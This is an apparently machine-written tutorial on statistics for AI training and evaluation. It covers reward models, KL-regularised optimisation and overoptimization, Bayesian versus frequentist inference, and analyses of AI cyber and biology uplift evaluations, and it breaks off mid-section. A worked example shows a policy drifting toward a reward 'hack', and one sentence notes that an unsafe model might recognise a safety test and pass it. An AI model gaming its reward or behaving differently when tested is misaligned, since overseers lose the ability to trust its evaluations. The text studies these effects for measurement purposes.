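The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives each answer a positive strength, e^r, where r is the answer's score. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, their strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. The difference in scores is the log odds that a person prefers A, so a difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 5 to every score would not change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

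Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood. If 7 of 10 people prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference between their scores is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The model also implies that if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent a group whose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

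If developers trained only for a high reward, the best possible model would give nothing but the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, π₀. The new model, π, then maximises

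J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here E is the average over answers y that π writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in J and write out the KL term, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

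J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only for identical distributions, so J is highest when π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof in this form.

Korbak and colleagues read π* as a Bayesian posterior. The original model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and Z takes the place of P(E). In odds form,

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

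Suppose the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model and people prefer A 73% of the time, or odds of 2.7 to 1. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by 2.7. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000 (the tenth power of the unrounded odds), so a modest majority shifts the model as much as overwhelming evidence would.

This reading explains the form of the optimum but doesn't show that the reward is right, because the "evidence" is an assumption that the model ought to be optimal for this reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy for what people want, and cite two experiments in which human judges agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the separate reward model by substituting the rearranged formula for r(y) into the Bradley–Terry model.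 Z cancels because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so developers can train directly on the comparisons with a cross-entropy loss.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of a faulty reward. A model can give a good answer, a mediocre one or a rare "hack", with true acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the hack on top. Applying the formula for π* at several values of β gives:

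| β | P(good) | P(mediocre) | P(hack) | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The average reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens, while true acceptability rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the same pattern in experiments where a "gold" reward model stood in for the true objective. In those experiments, adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

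Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it does, in the sense that π* gives some probability to every output the original model could produce. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that π* is itself collapsed at the low values of β common in practice. The two claims are compatible because a probability can be above zero and still be too small to matter in practice. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the good answer keeps a probability of about 1 in 20 million.

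GX-Chen and colleagues also note that two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the original model, whatever the value of β. If a reward model gives the same reward to a sound answer and a subtly harmful one, an optimally trained model will be just as likely to produce one relative to the other as the original was.

### Selecting on a noisy measure

Training for a high reward is one way of selecting on an imperfect measure. Suppose each answer has a true value V and a score S = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and both are standard normal. An answer scores 4. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density of V is proportional to

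exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(4 − v)²/2) = exp(−(v − 2)² − 4)

This is a normal curve centred on 2, so the expected true value is 2. Half the variance of the scores comes from error, so on average half of any high score is error, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. If we pick the best-scoring of 100 answers, its score averages about 3.5 and its true value about 1.8. The selection still helps, and picking from 1,000 answers would raise the average true value to about 2.3.

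That depends on the shape of the error distribution. A normal curve falls off so fast that a total of 4 probably comes from two moderate contributions. A value of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as probable as a value of 0 with an error of 4. A heavy-tailed distribution has a tail that falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score most likely comes from a single huge error, which leaves the true value near its average.

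To see the effect, suppose that the error has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of answers and 10 for the rest. This mixture is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but it behaves similarly over this range:

| Score | Expected true value, all errors with standard deviation 1 | Expected true value, 1% of errors with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
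| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can't be relied on to prevent this. If the rewards of the original model's answers are heavy-tailed, other models can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that the original model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. Moving 1% of the probability onto answers that score above 1,000 raises the average reward by about 10 or more and gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Moving only 0.001% onto answers that score above a million raises the average reward by at least as much, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the probability of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

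When the extreme scores come from error, the new model's answers are on average no better than the original's. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. They tested two open reward models and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only roughly 0.02, so it was no use for getting a high reward with a small penalty. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and they doubted that real reward errors are independent of true value.

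Later work has mostly looked for better penalties and ways to detect the problem. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. In the example above, the move has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 18 nats. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the rise in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. This prevents runaway scores but does not by itself improve the answers. For one set of experiments, they had to construct heavy-tailed rewards because common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

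*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. It assumes that an answer's true value has an upper limit and that the error in the reward is independent of that value. As n grows, the true value of the chosen answer keeps improving if the errors are normal, levels off if their tails fall exponentially, and returns to the average if their tails are heavy. Without independence, even normal errors, which have light tails, can make selection worse than a random choice. This can happen when errors are largest for the worst answers, because those answers then produce most of the extreme scores.

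They also checked 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data from 2024. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved a test of Python programming. With one of these reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their own measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting n would help.

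Such a check can't test selection from more answers than the data contains. If the reward model is wrong only about the answers it scores in the top 0.1%, the highest-scoring of 32 answers will be one of them about 3% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63% of the time.

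## Probability as degree of belief: the Bayesian case

On the Bayesian view, a probability is how strongly a person should believe something given what she knows. Two people with different information can give the same event different probabilities without either being wrong. One-off events, such as human extinction, can have probabilities too. Bayesians have to explain why degrees of belief should obey the same axioms as the probabilities of dice rolls. They have two main arguments, one about bets and one about consistent reasoning.

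### Bets that lose whatever happens

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at the betting argument independently. Ramsey wrote his paper, *Truth and Probability*, in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death at 26. According to the chapter *The subjective theory*, de Finetti said he had worked out his version by April 1928, and he was the first to publish, in 1930.

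A person's degree of belief in an event is the price, in pounds, at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Suppose a researcher prices tickets on when a company will release its next model at £0.20 for spring, £0.30 for summer and £0.60 for "spring or summer". A trader sells her the "spring or summer" ticket for £0.60 and buys the other two from her for £0.50 in total.

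| Release | Ticket she bought | Tickets she sold | Prices paid and received | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | +£1 | −£1 | −£0.10 | −£0.10 |
| Summer | +£1 | −£1 | −£0.10 | −£0.10 |
| Neither | £0 | £0 | −£0.10 | −£0.10 |

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. If she had priced "spring or summer" at £0.40, the trader could have reversed the trades and she would again have lost £0.10. The only safe price is £0.50, the sum of the other two prices, as the third axiom requires. Prices that obey all the axioms are safe against any finite set of bets. Each bet then has an expected gain of zero by her own probabilities, so the whole set does too, and she can't lose in every outcome.

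Bets also give the rule for conditional probability. Let £c be her price for a ticket that is refunded if B does not happen, and otherwise pays £1 if A happens. Two ordinary tickets would give her the same payments, one that pays £1 if A and B both happen and one that pays £c if B does not happen. Together they must also cost £c, so c = P(A and B) + c × (1 − P(B)), which gives c = P(A and B) / P(B).

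The argument assumes that the researcher would buy and sell at the same price, that several bets together are worth the sum of their separate values, and that somebody can settle them. Many people would name a lower price for buying than for selling, and nobody may ever be able to settle a bet on "this model is unsafe". Defenders reply that the money only serves to expose an inconsistency, since she valued the same payment at £0.60 as one ticket and at £0.50 as two tickets.

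All these prices also apply at a single moment. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the axioms don't require her belief in A after she learns B to equal her old P(A | B). Updating by Bayes' theorem is an extra assumption, which later Bayesians have tried to justify with bets placed before and after she learns B.

### Consistent reasoning

In 1946, Richard Cox, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, published an article deriving the rules of probability without appealing to bets. He later expanded it into a book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). The physicist Edwin Jaynes built his textbook, *Probability Theory* (2003), on this derivation. He imagines designing a robot that judges how plausible statements are. The robot must represent plausibility by a real number, agree with common sense about whether evidence makes a statement more or less plausible, and be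 consistent. Consistency includes reaching the same answer by every valid route, using all the relevant evidence, and giving equal plausibilities in equal states of knowledge. Jaynes claims that only the rules of probability meet these requirements.

Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, sets out the proof with its assumptions made explicit. The plausibility of "A and B" is assumed to depend only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, through a continuous function F that increases with both. "A and B and C" can be grouped in two ways, which must agree, so

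F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

where x is the plausibility of A given B and C, y that of B given C, and z that of C. Multiplication has this property, and a theorem by János Aczél shows that any such F is multiplication on some other scale. That is, there is an increasing function w for which w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y). This is the product rule, w(A and B) = w(A | B) × w(B).

Combining A with a statement that is certain can't change A's plausibility, so w must give certainty the value 1. Any positive power of w also obeys the product rule. Van Horn chooses the power that gives ½ to a statement exactly as plausible as its negation. He also assumes that the plausibility of A determines the plausibility of "not A", and shows that on this scale the two must add up to 1.

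A reasoner may still use a different scale, such as percentages, as long as it converts to probability. The assumption that F always increases is essential. Suppose a reasoner instead takes the plausibility of "A and B" to be the smaller of x and y. If x is 0.9 and y is 0.3, the result is 0.3, and raising x to 0.95 doesn't change it. This rule satisfies all the other requirements but can't be converted to probability.

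Critics also object to representing a degree of belief with a single number. Glenn Shafer, who developed a theory with separate numbers for belief and doubt, uses the example of whether there is life around the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about it might assign ½ each to "life" and "no life". But if she lists "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets" and treats them alike, the probability of life becomes ⅓. Van Horn replies that the longer list adds the information that life requires planets, so the two answers describe different states of knowledge. He concedes that Bayesians have many ways of representing ignorance and don't agree on which is right.

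Van Horn's version also requires that plausibilities can take values throughout the range from false to true. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, considers the assumptions behind such proofs "rather strong and, arguably, not natural". He had earlier constructed a counterexample with finitely many statements. Van Horn answers that a general logic should work for every subject, and that even one statement can have infinitely many possible plausibilities. For example, the probability that an atom decays within an hour depends on its half-life, which could be any positive number.

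Neither argument determines which probabilities a researcher should start with. A researcher who gives a 2% probability that a model is unsafe can be just as consistent as one who gives 50%. De Finetti accepted this, but Jaynes wanted people with the same information to give the same probabilities. Van Horn notes that Jaynes's method for finding those probabilities sometimes yields several answers or none.

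### Updating on ten attempts

Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Suppose the attempts are independent and share an unknown success rate p. A Bayesian describes her uncertainty about p with a distribution, and a convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

with mean a / (a + b). The likelihood of k successes in n attempts is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with k added to a and n − k added to b. Updating therefore only means adding the successes and failures to the prior's two numbers.

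Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally probable. After 3 successes and 7 failures, it becomes Beta(4, 8). A sceptic might object that a low rate was more probable from the start because no model had ever completed this attack. Her prior might be Beta(1, 9), which is what the uniform prior becomes after eight failures by comparable models. It gives only a 4% probability to a success rate above 30%.

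AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The two priors give these results:

| Successes | Prior | Posterior | Mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that p is above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(4, 8) | 0.33 | 0.11–0.61 | 11% |
| 3 of 10 | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(4, 16) | 0.20 | 0.06–0.40 | 0.2% |
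| 6 of 10 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 | 0.31–0.83 | 73% |
| 6 of 10 | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(7, 13) | 0.35 | 0.16–0.57 | 8% |

A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior and the assumptions about the attempts. Over many repeated evaluations, the share of such intervals that contain the true value may differ from 95%, and researchers study it by simulation.

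The choice of prior affects the estimated success rate a lot, but it affects the comparison between checkpoints much less. The probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate is 0.90 with uniform priors and 0.87 with the sceptical prior for both, up from 0.5 before any data. This calculation allows for uncertainty about both rates, whereas the earlier one fixed the first checkpoint's rate at 30%.

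These figures assume that the two rates are unrelated before seeing the data, although two checkpoints of the same model probably perform similarly. A prior that reflected this would pull the two estimates towards each other. The figures also leave out further evidence of improvement, since the newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had not completed it. The success rate p applies to a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expects that a higher limit would raise it.

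The posterior doesn't depend on why the testing stopped. If AISI had planned to stop at the third success and reached it on the tenth attempt, the likelihood would still have been proportional to p³(1 − p)⁷. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes saving money by ending an evaluation once its credible interval is narrow enough. Frequentists object to ignoring the stopping rule, because the rule affects how often a procedure leads to errors.

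### Whose prior?

The same three successes give an 11% probability that p is above 50% under one prior and 0.2% under the other. If a safety decision depended on that threshold, the choice of prior could decide it. One response is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under several reasonable priors and shows which conclusions change. Here the analysis would still support the claim that the newer checkpoint is better, but not any claim about the 50% threshold.

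More data would also bring the two researchers' estimates closer together. After 30 successes in 100 attempts, their posterior means would be 0.30 and 0.28, and after 300 in 1,000 they would differ by about 0.002. This convergence is little help to an evaluator who can run only ten attempts. It also fails for a researcher who gives some value a prior probability of exactly zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

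Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) answer in *HiBayES* that a stated prior can at least be criticised. Their paper presents a framework developed at AISI for analysing evaluations, and it recommends mildly informative priors and prior predictive checks. To run such a check, the researcher works out what results her prior predicts before she looks at the data. The uniform prior makes every count from 0 to 10 equally probable, so it gives a 9% chance of ten successes out of ten on an attack that no model had ever completed. The sceptical prior gives a 47% chance of no successes and a 12% chance of three or more. Many researchers would find these predictions more believable, and the actual result was not very surprising under this prior.

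These checks can also expose priors that only look neutral. Analysts often put the prior on the log odds of success. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 assigns about 65% of its probability to success rates below 1% or above 99%, though its width may make it seem cautious. With a standard deviation of 1, about 95% of the probability lies between success rates of 12% and 88%.

### Hierarchical models and partial pooling

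Evaluations usually contain many tasks with a few runs each. Partial pooling estimates each task's success rate from its own runs and those of the other tasks. This is a compromise between assuming that all tasks share one success rate, which ignores real differences between them, and using only each task's own runs, which would give a task with two lucky runs an estimate of 100%.

Suppose the success rates of similar tasks follow a Beta(3, 3) distribution, centred on 50%. A task with 2 successes in 2 runs gets an estimate of 5/8, or 63%, instead of 100%. A task with 45 successes in 50 runs gets 48/56, or 86%, instead of 90%. Both estimates move towards the centre, an effect called shrinkage, and the one with less data moves further. A hierarchical model estimates the spread of success rates from all the tasks together instead of fixing the two 3s in advance.

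In HiBayES, the basic structure for several domains (subject areas) is

correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log[pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)] = θⱼ

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here nⱼ is the number of questions in domain j, pⱼ is the success rate there, and "~" means "has the distribution". The centre μ and the spread σ have their own priors. The smaller σ is, the more information the domains share. The same structure extends to questions within subdomains or to several AI models.

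Luettgau and colleagues first used a Bayesian model to analyse Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The posterior mean accuracy was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). They also ran a conventional t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, and got 27.3, far more than chance would produce.

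They note that their intervals are much wider than the conventional error bars, but those bars extend only one standard error either way. A conventional 95% interval for coding runs from about 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs. They also criticise the t-test for needing equal numbers of questions. Only the paired version needs this, and they use the unpaired version in their second example, which compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. Both methods find similar differences in that example.

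The overall score did change. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two domain scores, and an analyst could get a similar figure by averaging them. Which figure is more useful depends on the mix of work the model will do.

Partial pooling should matter most when there is little data, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. But the prior also has the most influence when there is little data. Their prior for σ is concentrated below 0.2, although the two domains differed by about 1.8 in log odds. They had thousands of questions, which was enough data to override the prior. A rough calculation suggests that with 20 questions per domain and the same scores, the prior would have pulled the domain estimates from 47% and 84% to within a few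 points of each other.

Their examples can't show how well the method performs with so little data, because even the third, with about ten runs per task, has 11,650 observations in total. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives more direct evidence for a related method, which models success rates across tasks as a mixture of Beta distributions. Its estimates from five trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80. Even with pooling, extra runs can't substitute for more tasks, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows in an example with 20 tasks.

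Safety researchers have also used partial pooling in experiments on people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared how beginners with a language model and beginners with the internet performed on five tasks. The researchers fitted statistical models with and without pooling across tasks. They used cross-validation, which measures how well a statistical model predicts results left out of the fitting, and chose a pooled model that also allowed for each participant's skill.

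The HiBayES rule for comparing two AI models needs caution. Luettgau and colleagues treat the models as equivalent if one credible interval lies entirely inside the other, and the result as inconclusive if the intervals partly overlap. Suppose one model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 500 of 1,000. With uniform priors, the second interval, 0.47 to 0.53, lies inside the first, 0.11 to 0.61, so the rule would call the models equivalent, even though there is about an 89% probability that the first is worse. The rule would call the comparison between the two Mythos checkpoints inconclusive, despite a 90% probability that the newer one is better. It is safer to calculate the probability of a difference directly. To support a claim of equivalence, an analyst can calculate the probability that the difference is too small to matter.

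### When the statistical model is wrong

A posterior can put high probability on a false hypothesis if the true one is not among those considered. Suppose a researcher considers only success rates of 30% and 60%, with equal prior probabilities, but the true rate is 50%. After 50 successes in 100 runs, her odds are about 790 to 1 in favour of 60%. More data would make her more certain, because the posterior concentrates on whichever candidate has the smaller KL divergence from the truth, even if that candidate is false.

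A posterior predictive check can reveal the problem by simulating new data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. If the success rate were 60%, the researcher would see 50 or fewer successes in 100 only about 3% of the time, which should make her doubt both candidates. Bayes' theorem can't reveal this, because it only compares the hypotheses on her list. Like a frequentist test, the check considers how often a result this extreme would occur if the hypothesis were true.

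Luettgau and colleagues' third example involved a different error. They ran four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for agents, and most tasks were either always solved or never solved. A binomial model fits such results badly, so they let each task's success rate vary according to a Beta distribution. This version scored better on an estimate of how well it would predict new data. Such a comparison only ranks the candidates, so the best of them may still be poor.

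Some errors can't be found by checking predictions, because several explanations predict the same data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns of this problem in leaderboards that combine different AI models with different scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Suppose model A has run only with one scaffold and model B only with another, and A's agent scores 10 points higher. If the prior has the same standard deviation for model effects and scaffold effects, a simple hierarchical analysis attributes 5 of the 10 points to the model. If the standard deviation for models is twice as large, it attributes 8. More runs of the same two agents would make the estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't change how the analysis divides it. Separating the two effects requires running each model with the other's scaffold.

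## Probability as long-run frequency: the case for controlling error rates

Frequentists define the probability of an event as the share of cases in which it happens over many repetitions of the same process. A model's success rate on a task is a fixed but unknown number, so a frequentist assigns no probability to the claim that it is above 30%. Instead, she assigns probabilities to the results a method would produce if she used it repeatedly, and judges the method by how often it would lead her to a wrong conclusion.

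Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that any test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true. They looked instead for rules of behaviour that would ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". One such rule is to calculate a number from the data and reject the hypothesis if the number exceeds a limit set in advance. We may then be able to prove that anyone who follows the rule will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, 1% of the time and false ones often enough.

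### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 independent runs. The estimated success rate is 0.30. Its standard error, the standard deviation of the estimate over many repeats of the study, is about √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.046. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.21 to 0.39.

The 95% is the coverage of the procedure. If many researchers calculated intervals this way from valid studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this doesn't give any single interval a 95% probability of containing it. A researcher needs a prior to assign that probability. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for 30 successes in 100 runs is 0.22 to 0.40, so the two methods can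 give almost the same numbers, though the numbers have different meanings.

If a study is repeated with the same precision, the new estimate has an 83% chance of falling inside the first study's 95% confidence interval, according to Greenland and colleagues. The chance is below 95% because the new estimate has its own random error.

### P-values and Fisher's exact test

A null hypothesis is the claim under test, usually that there is no difference or no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis's prediction as the observed one, assuming that the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model are true.

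The British statistician Ronald Fisher devised an exact test for comparing two small groups. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10, which makes 9 successes in 20 attempts. If the two have the same success rate, every way of distributing the 9 successes among the 20 attempts is equally probable. The probability that exactly k of them belong to the newer checkpoint is

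C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

For k = 6, this is 210 × 120 / 167,960 = 0.150. Adding the probabilities for 7, 8 and 9 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.185. A two-sided test also counts results that favour the earlier checkpoint just as strongly, which doubles the p-value to 0.37.

The Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gave a 0.90 probability that the newer checkpoint is better. This is compatible with the p-value because the two calculations measure different things. The p-value is how often chance would produce a gap this large between two equally good checkpoints. The 0.90 comes from a prior that gives zero probability to exactly equal rates. If the prior instead gave equal rates a 50% probability, and was otherwise uniform, the calculation would give a 46% probability that the rates are equal and a 48% probability that the newer checkpoint is better.

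Both schools can agree that the evidence is weak. The results are only about 2.5 times as probable under the best-fitting success rates, 60% and 30%, as under a shared rate of 45%. A frequentist would also ask what happens if 0.90 becomes the threshold for announcing an improvement. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, a developer using that threshold would announce an improvement in about 13% of such comparisons.

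### Two kinds of error

A test can err by rejecting a true null hypothesis (a type I error) or by failing to reject a false one (a type II error). Neyman and Pearson compare these to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. Which error is worse depends on the consequences, and they leave that judgement to the investigator. For a safety evaluator, a type I error may mean restricting a harmless model, and a type II error may mean releasing a dangerous one.

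Researchers usually limit type I errors to 5% by rejecting the null hypothesis only when the p-value is 0.05 or less, and they call such a result statistically significant. Power is the probability that a study will reject the null hypothesis if there is a real effect of a given size. With ten attempts per checkpoint and true success rates of 30% and 60%, Fisher's two-sided test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. A p-value of 0.37 from such a small study is therefore no reason to believe the checkpoints are equally good.

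### What a p-value does not mean

Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and other professionals interpret these results. In one study, 80% of the research methods teachers misjudged at least one of six false statements about a significant result. In another, about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that six statements about a confidence interval were all false, although critics have challenged the questionnaire.

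The most common mistake is to read the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Like the prosecutor's fallacy, this confuses the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. A 5% limit on type I errors also doesn't mean that 5% of significant results are wrong. Suppose 10% of the changes a laboratory tests have a real effect, and its tests have 80% power. Out of 1,000 tests, 80 will correctly find an effect and 45 will find one that doesn't exist, so 36% of the significant results will be false.

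Statistical significance also doesn't show that an effect is large, because a very big study can detect a trivial one. Nor does a non-significant result show that there is no effect. Greenland and colleagues note that five studies with p-values of 0.10 are each non-significant, but together give a p-value of 0.01. Confidence intervals help readers avoid mistaking non-significance for "no effect". In research that Lytsy and colleagues describe, 39% of students made this mistake when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

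A small p-value can also come from a false assumption elsewhere in the model. Fisher's test assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody chose the comparison because it looked impressive. If either assumption fails, a p-value of 0.01 may not be evidence that one checkpoint is better.

### Severe testing

Neyman and Pearson's rules control error rates over many uses, but a researcher usually wants to know what one result shows. According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo (1992), Pearson himself did not see tests as routines for accepting and rejecting hypotheses. She has since developed an account of evidence based on error rates. It aims to find well-tested claims, which *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) distinguishes from highly probable ones.

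Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two requirements. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have had a high probability of doing worse in the test if it were false. Her example is a body of water whose temperature should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The average of 100 readings is 152, with a standard error of 1. To find how severely this tests the claim that the true mean is above 151, we suppose that it is exactly 151 and calculate the probability of an average below 152. The same calculation for other claims gives:

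| Claim about the true mean | Severity |
|---|---|
| Above 150 | 0.98 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 |
| Above 152 | 0.50 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 |

The readings are good evidence that the water is too warm but poor evidence that it is more than 3 degrees too warm. Reporting only that the result is significant at the 5% level would hide this difference.

If an unsafe model would recognise a safety test and pass it anyway, passing that test does almost nothing to support a claim of safety, on either the frequentist or the Bayesian account.

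Unlike a Bayesian posterior, severity depends on the stopping rule. Suppose a researcher tests her data ten times as they accumulate, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If there is no effect, she will still get a significant result about 19% of the time. Mayo considers such a result weaker evidence than the same p-value from a single planned test, because the procedure so often produces false positives.

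Bayesians have some protection against this. If a researcher specifies both hypotheses in advance, she has at most a 1 in 20 chance of seeing a likelihood ratio of 20 or more in favour of the false one, however long she keeps collecting data. She loses this protection if she invents a hypothesis to fit the data. Mayo also objects that data can strongly favour a hypothesis just because the alternative is bad. For example, a single white swan overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly tests whether the proportion is 90%.

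Severity can mislead when the base rate is known. Fewer than 1% of the flags from the classifier described earlier were correct, even though a flag looks like a severe test of the claim that a request is harmful, because the classifier flags only 1% of harmless requests. Mayo accepts prior probabilities in special cases where they are real frequencies, such as the share of requests that are harmful. The claim "this model is unsafe" has no such frequency, so a severe tester can report only how well it has been tested.

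### A randomised trial with laboratory novices

The trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how much these distinctions matter. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus, using non-pathogenic materials. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The primary endpoint, the main outcome researchers name in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

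Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more persistent than those who don't. In a randomised trial, only chance can create such differences between the groups at the start, and the p-value accounts for chance. Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their work did not.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI had made no difference to anybody, the same nine people would have succeeded whichever group they were in. A random division of the 153 participants would then put at least four of the nine in the AI group 76% of the time, so the trial's one-sided p-value is 0.76. As Lytsy and colleagues explain, this reasoning needs no assumptions beyond the randomisation, but it applies only to the people in the experiment.

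The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped people complete the core tasks, but the interval includes a doubling of the success rate.

### How large the trial needed to be

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder than any of them expected, and rare successes give little information about the difference between groups.

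A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

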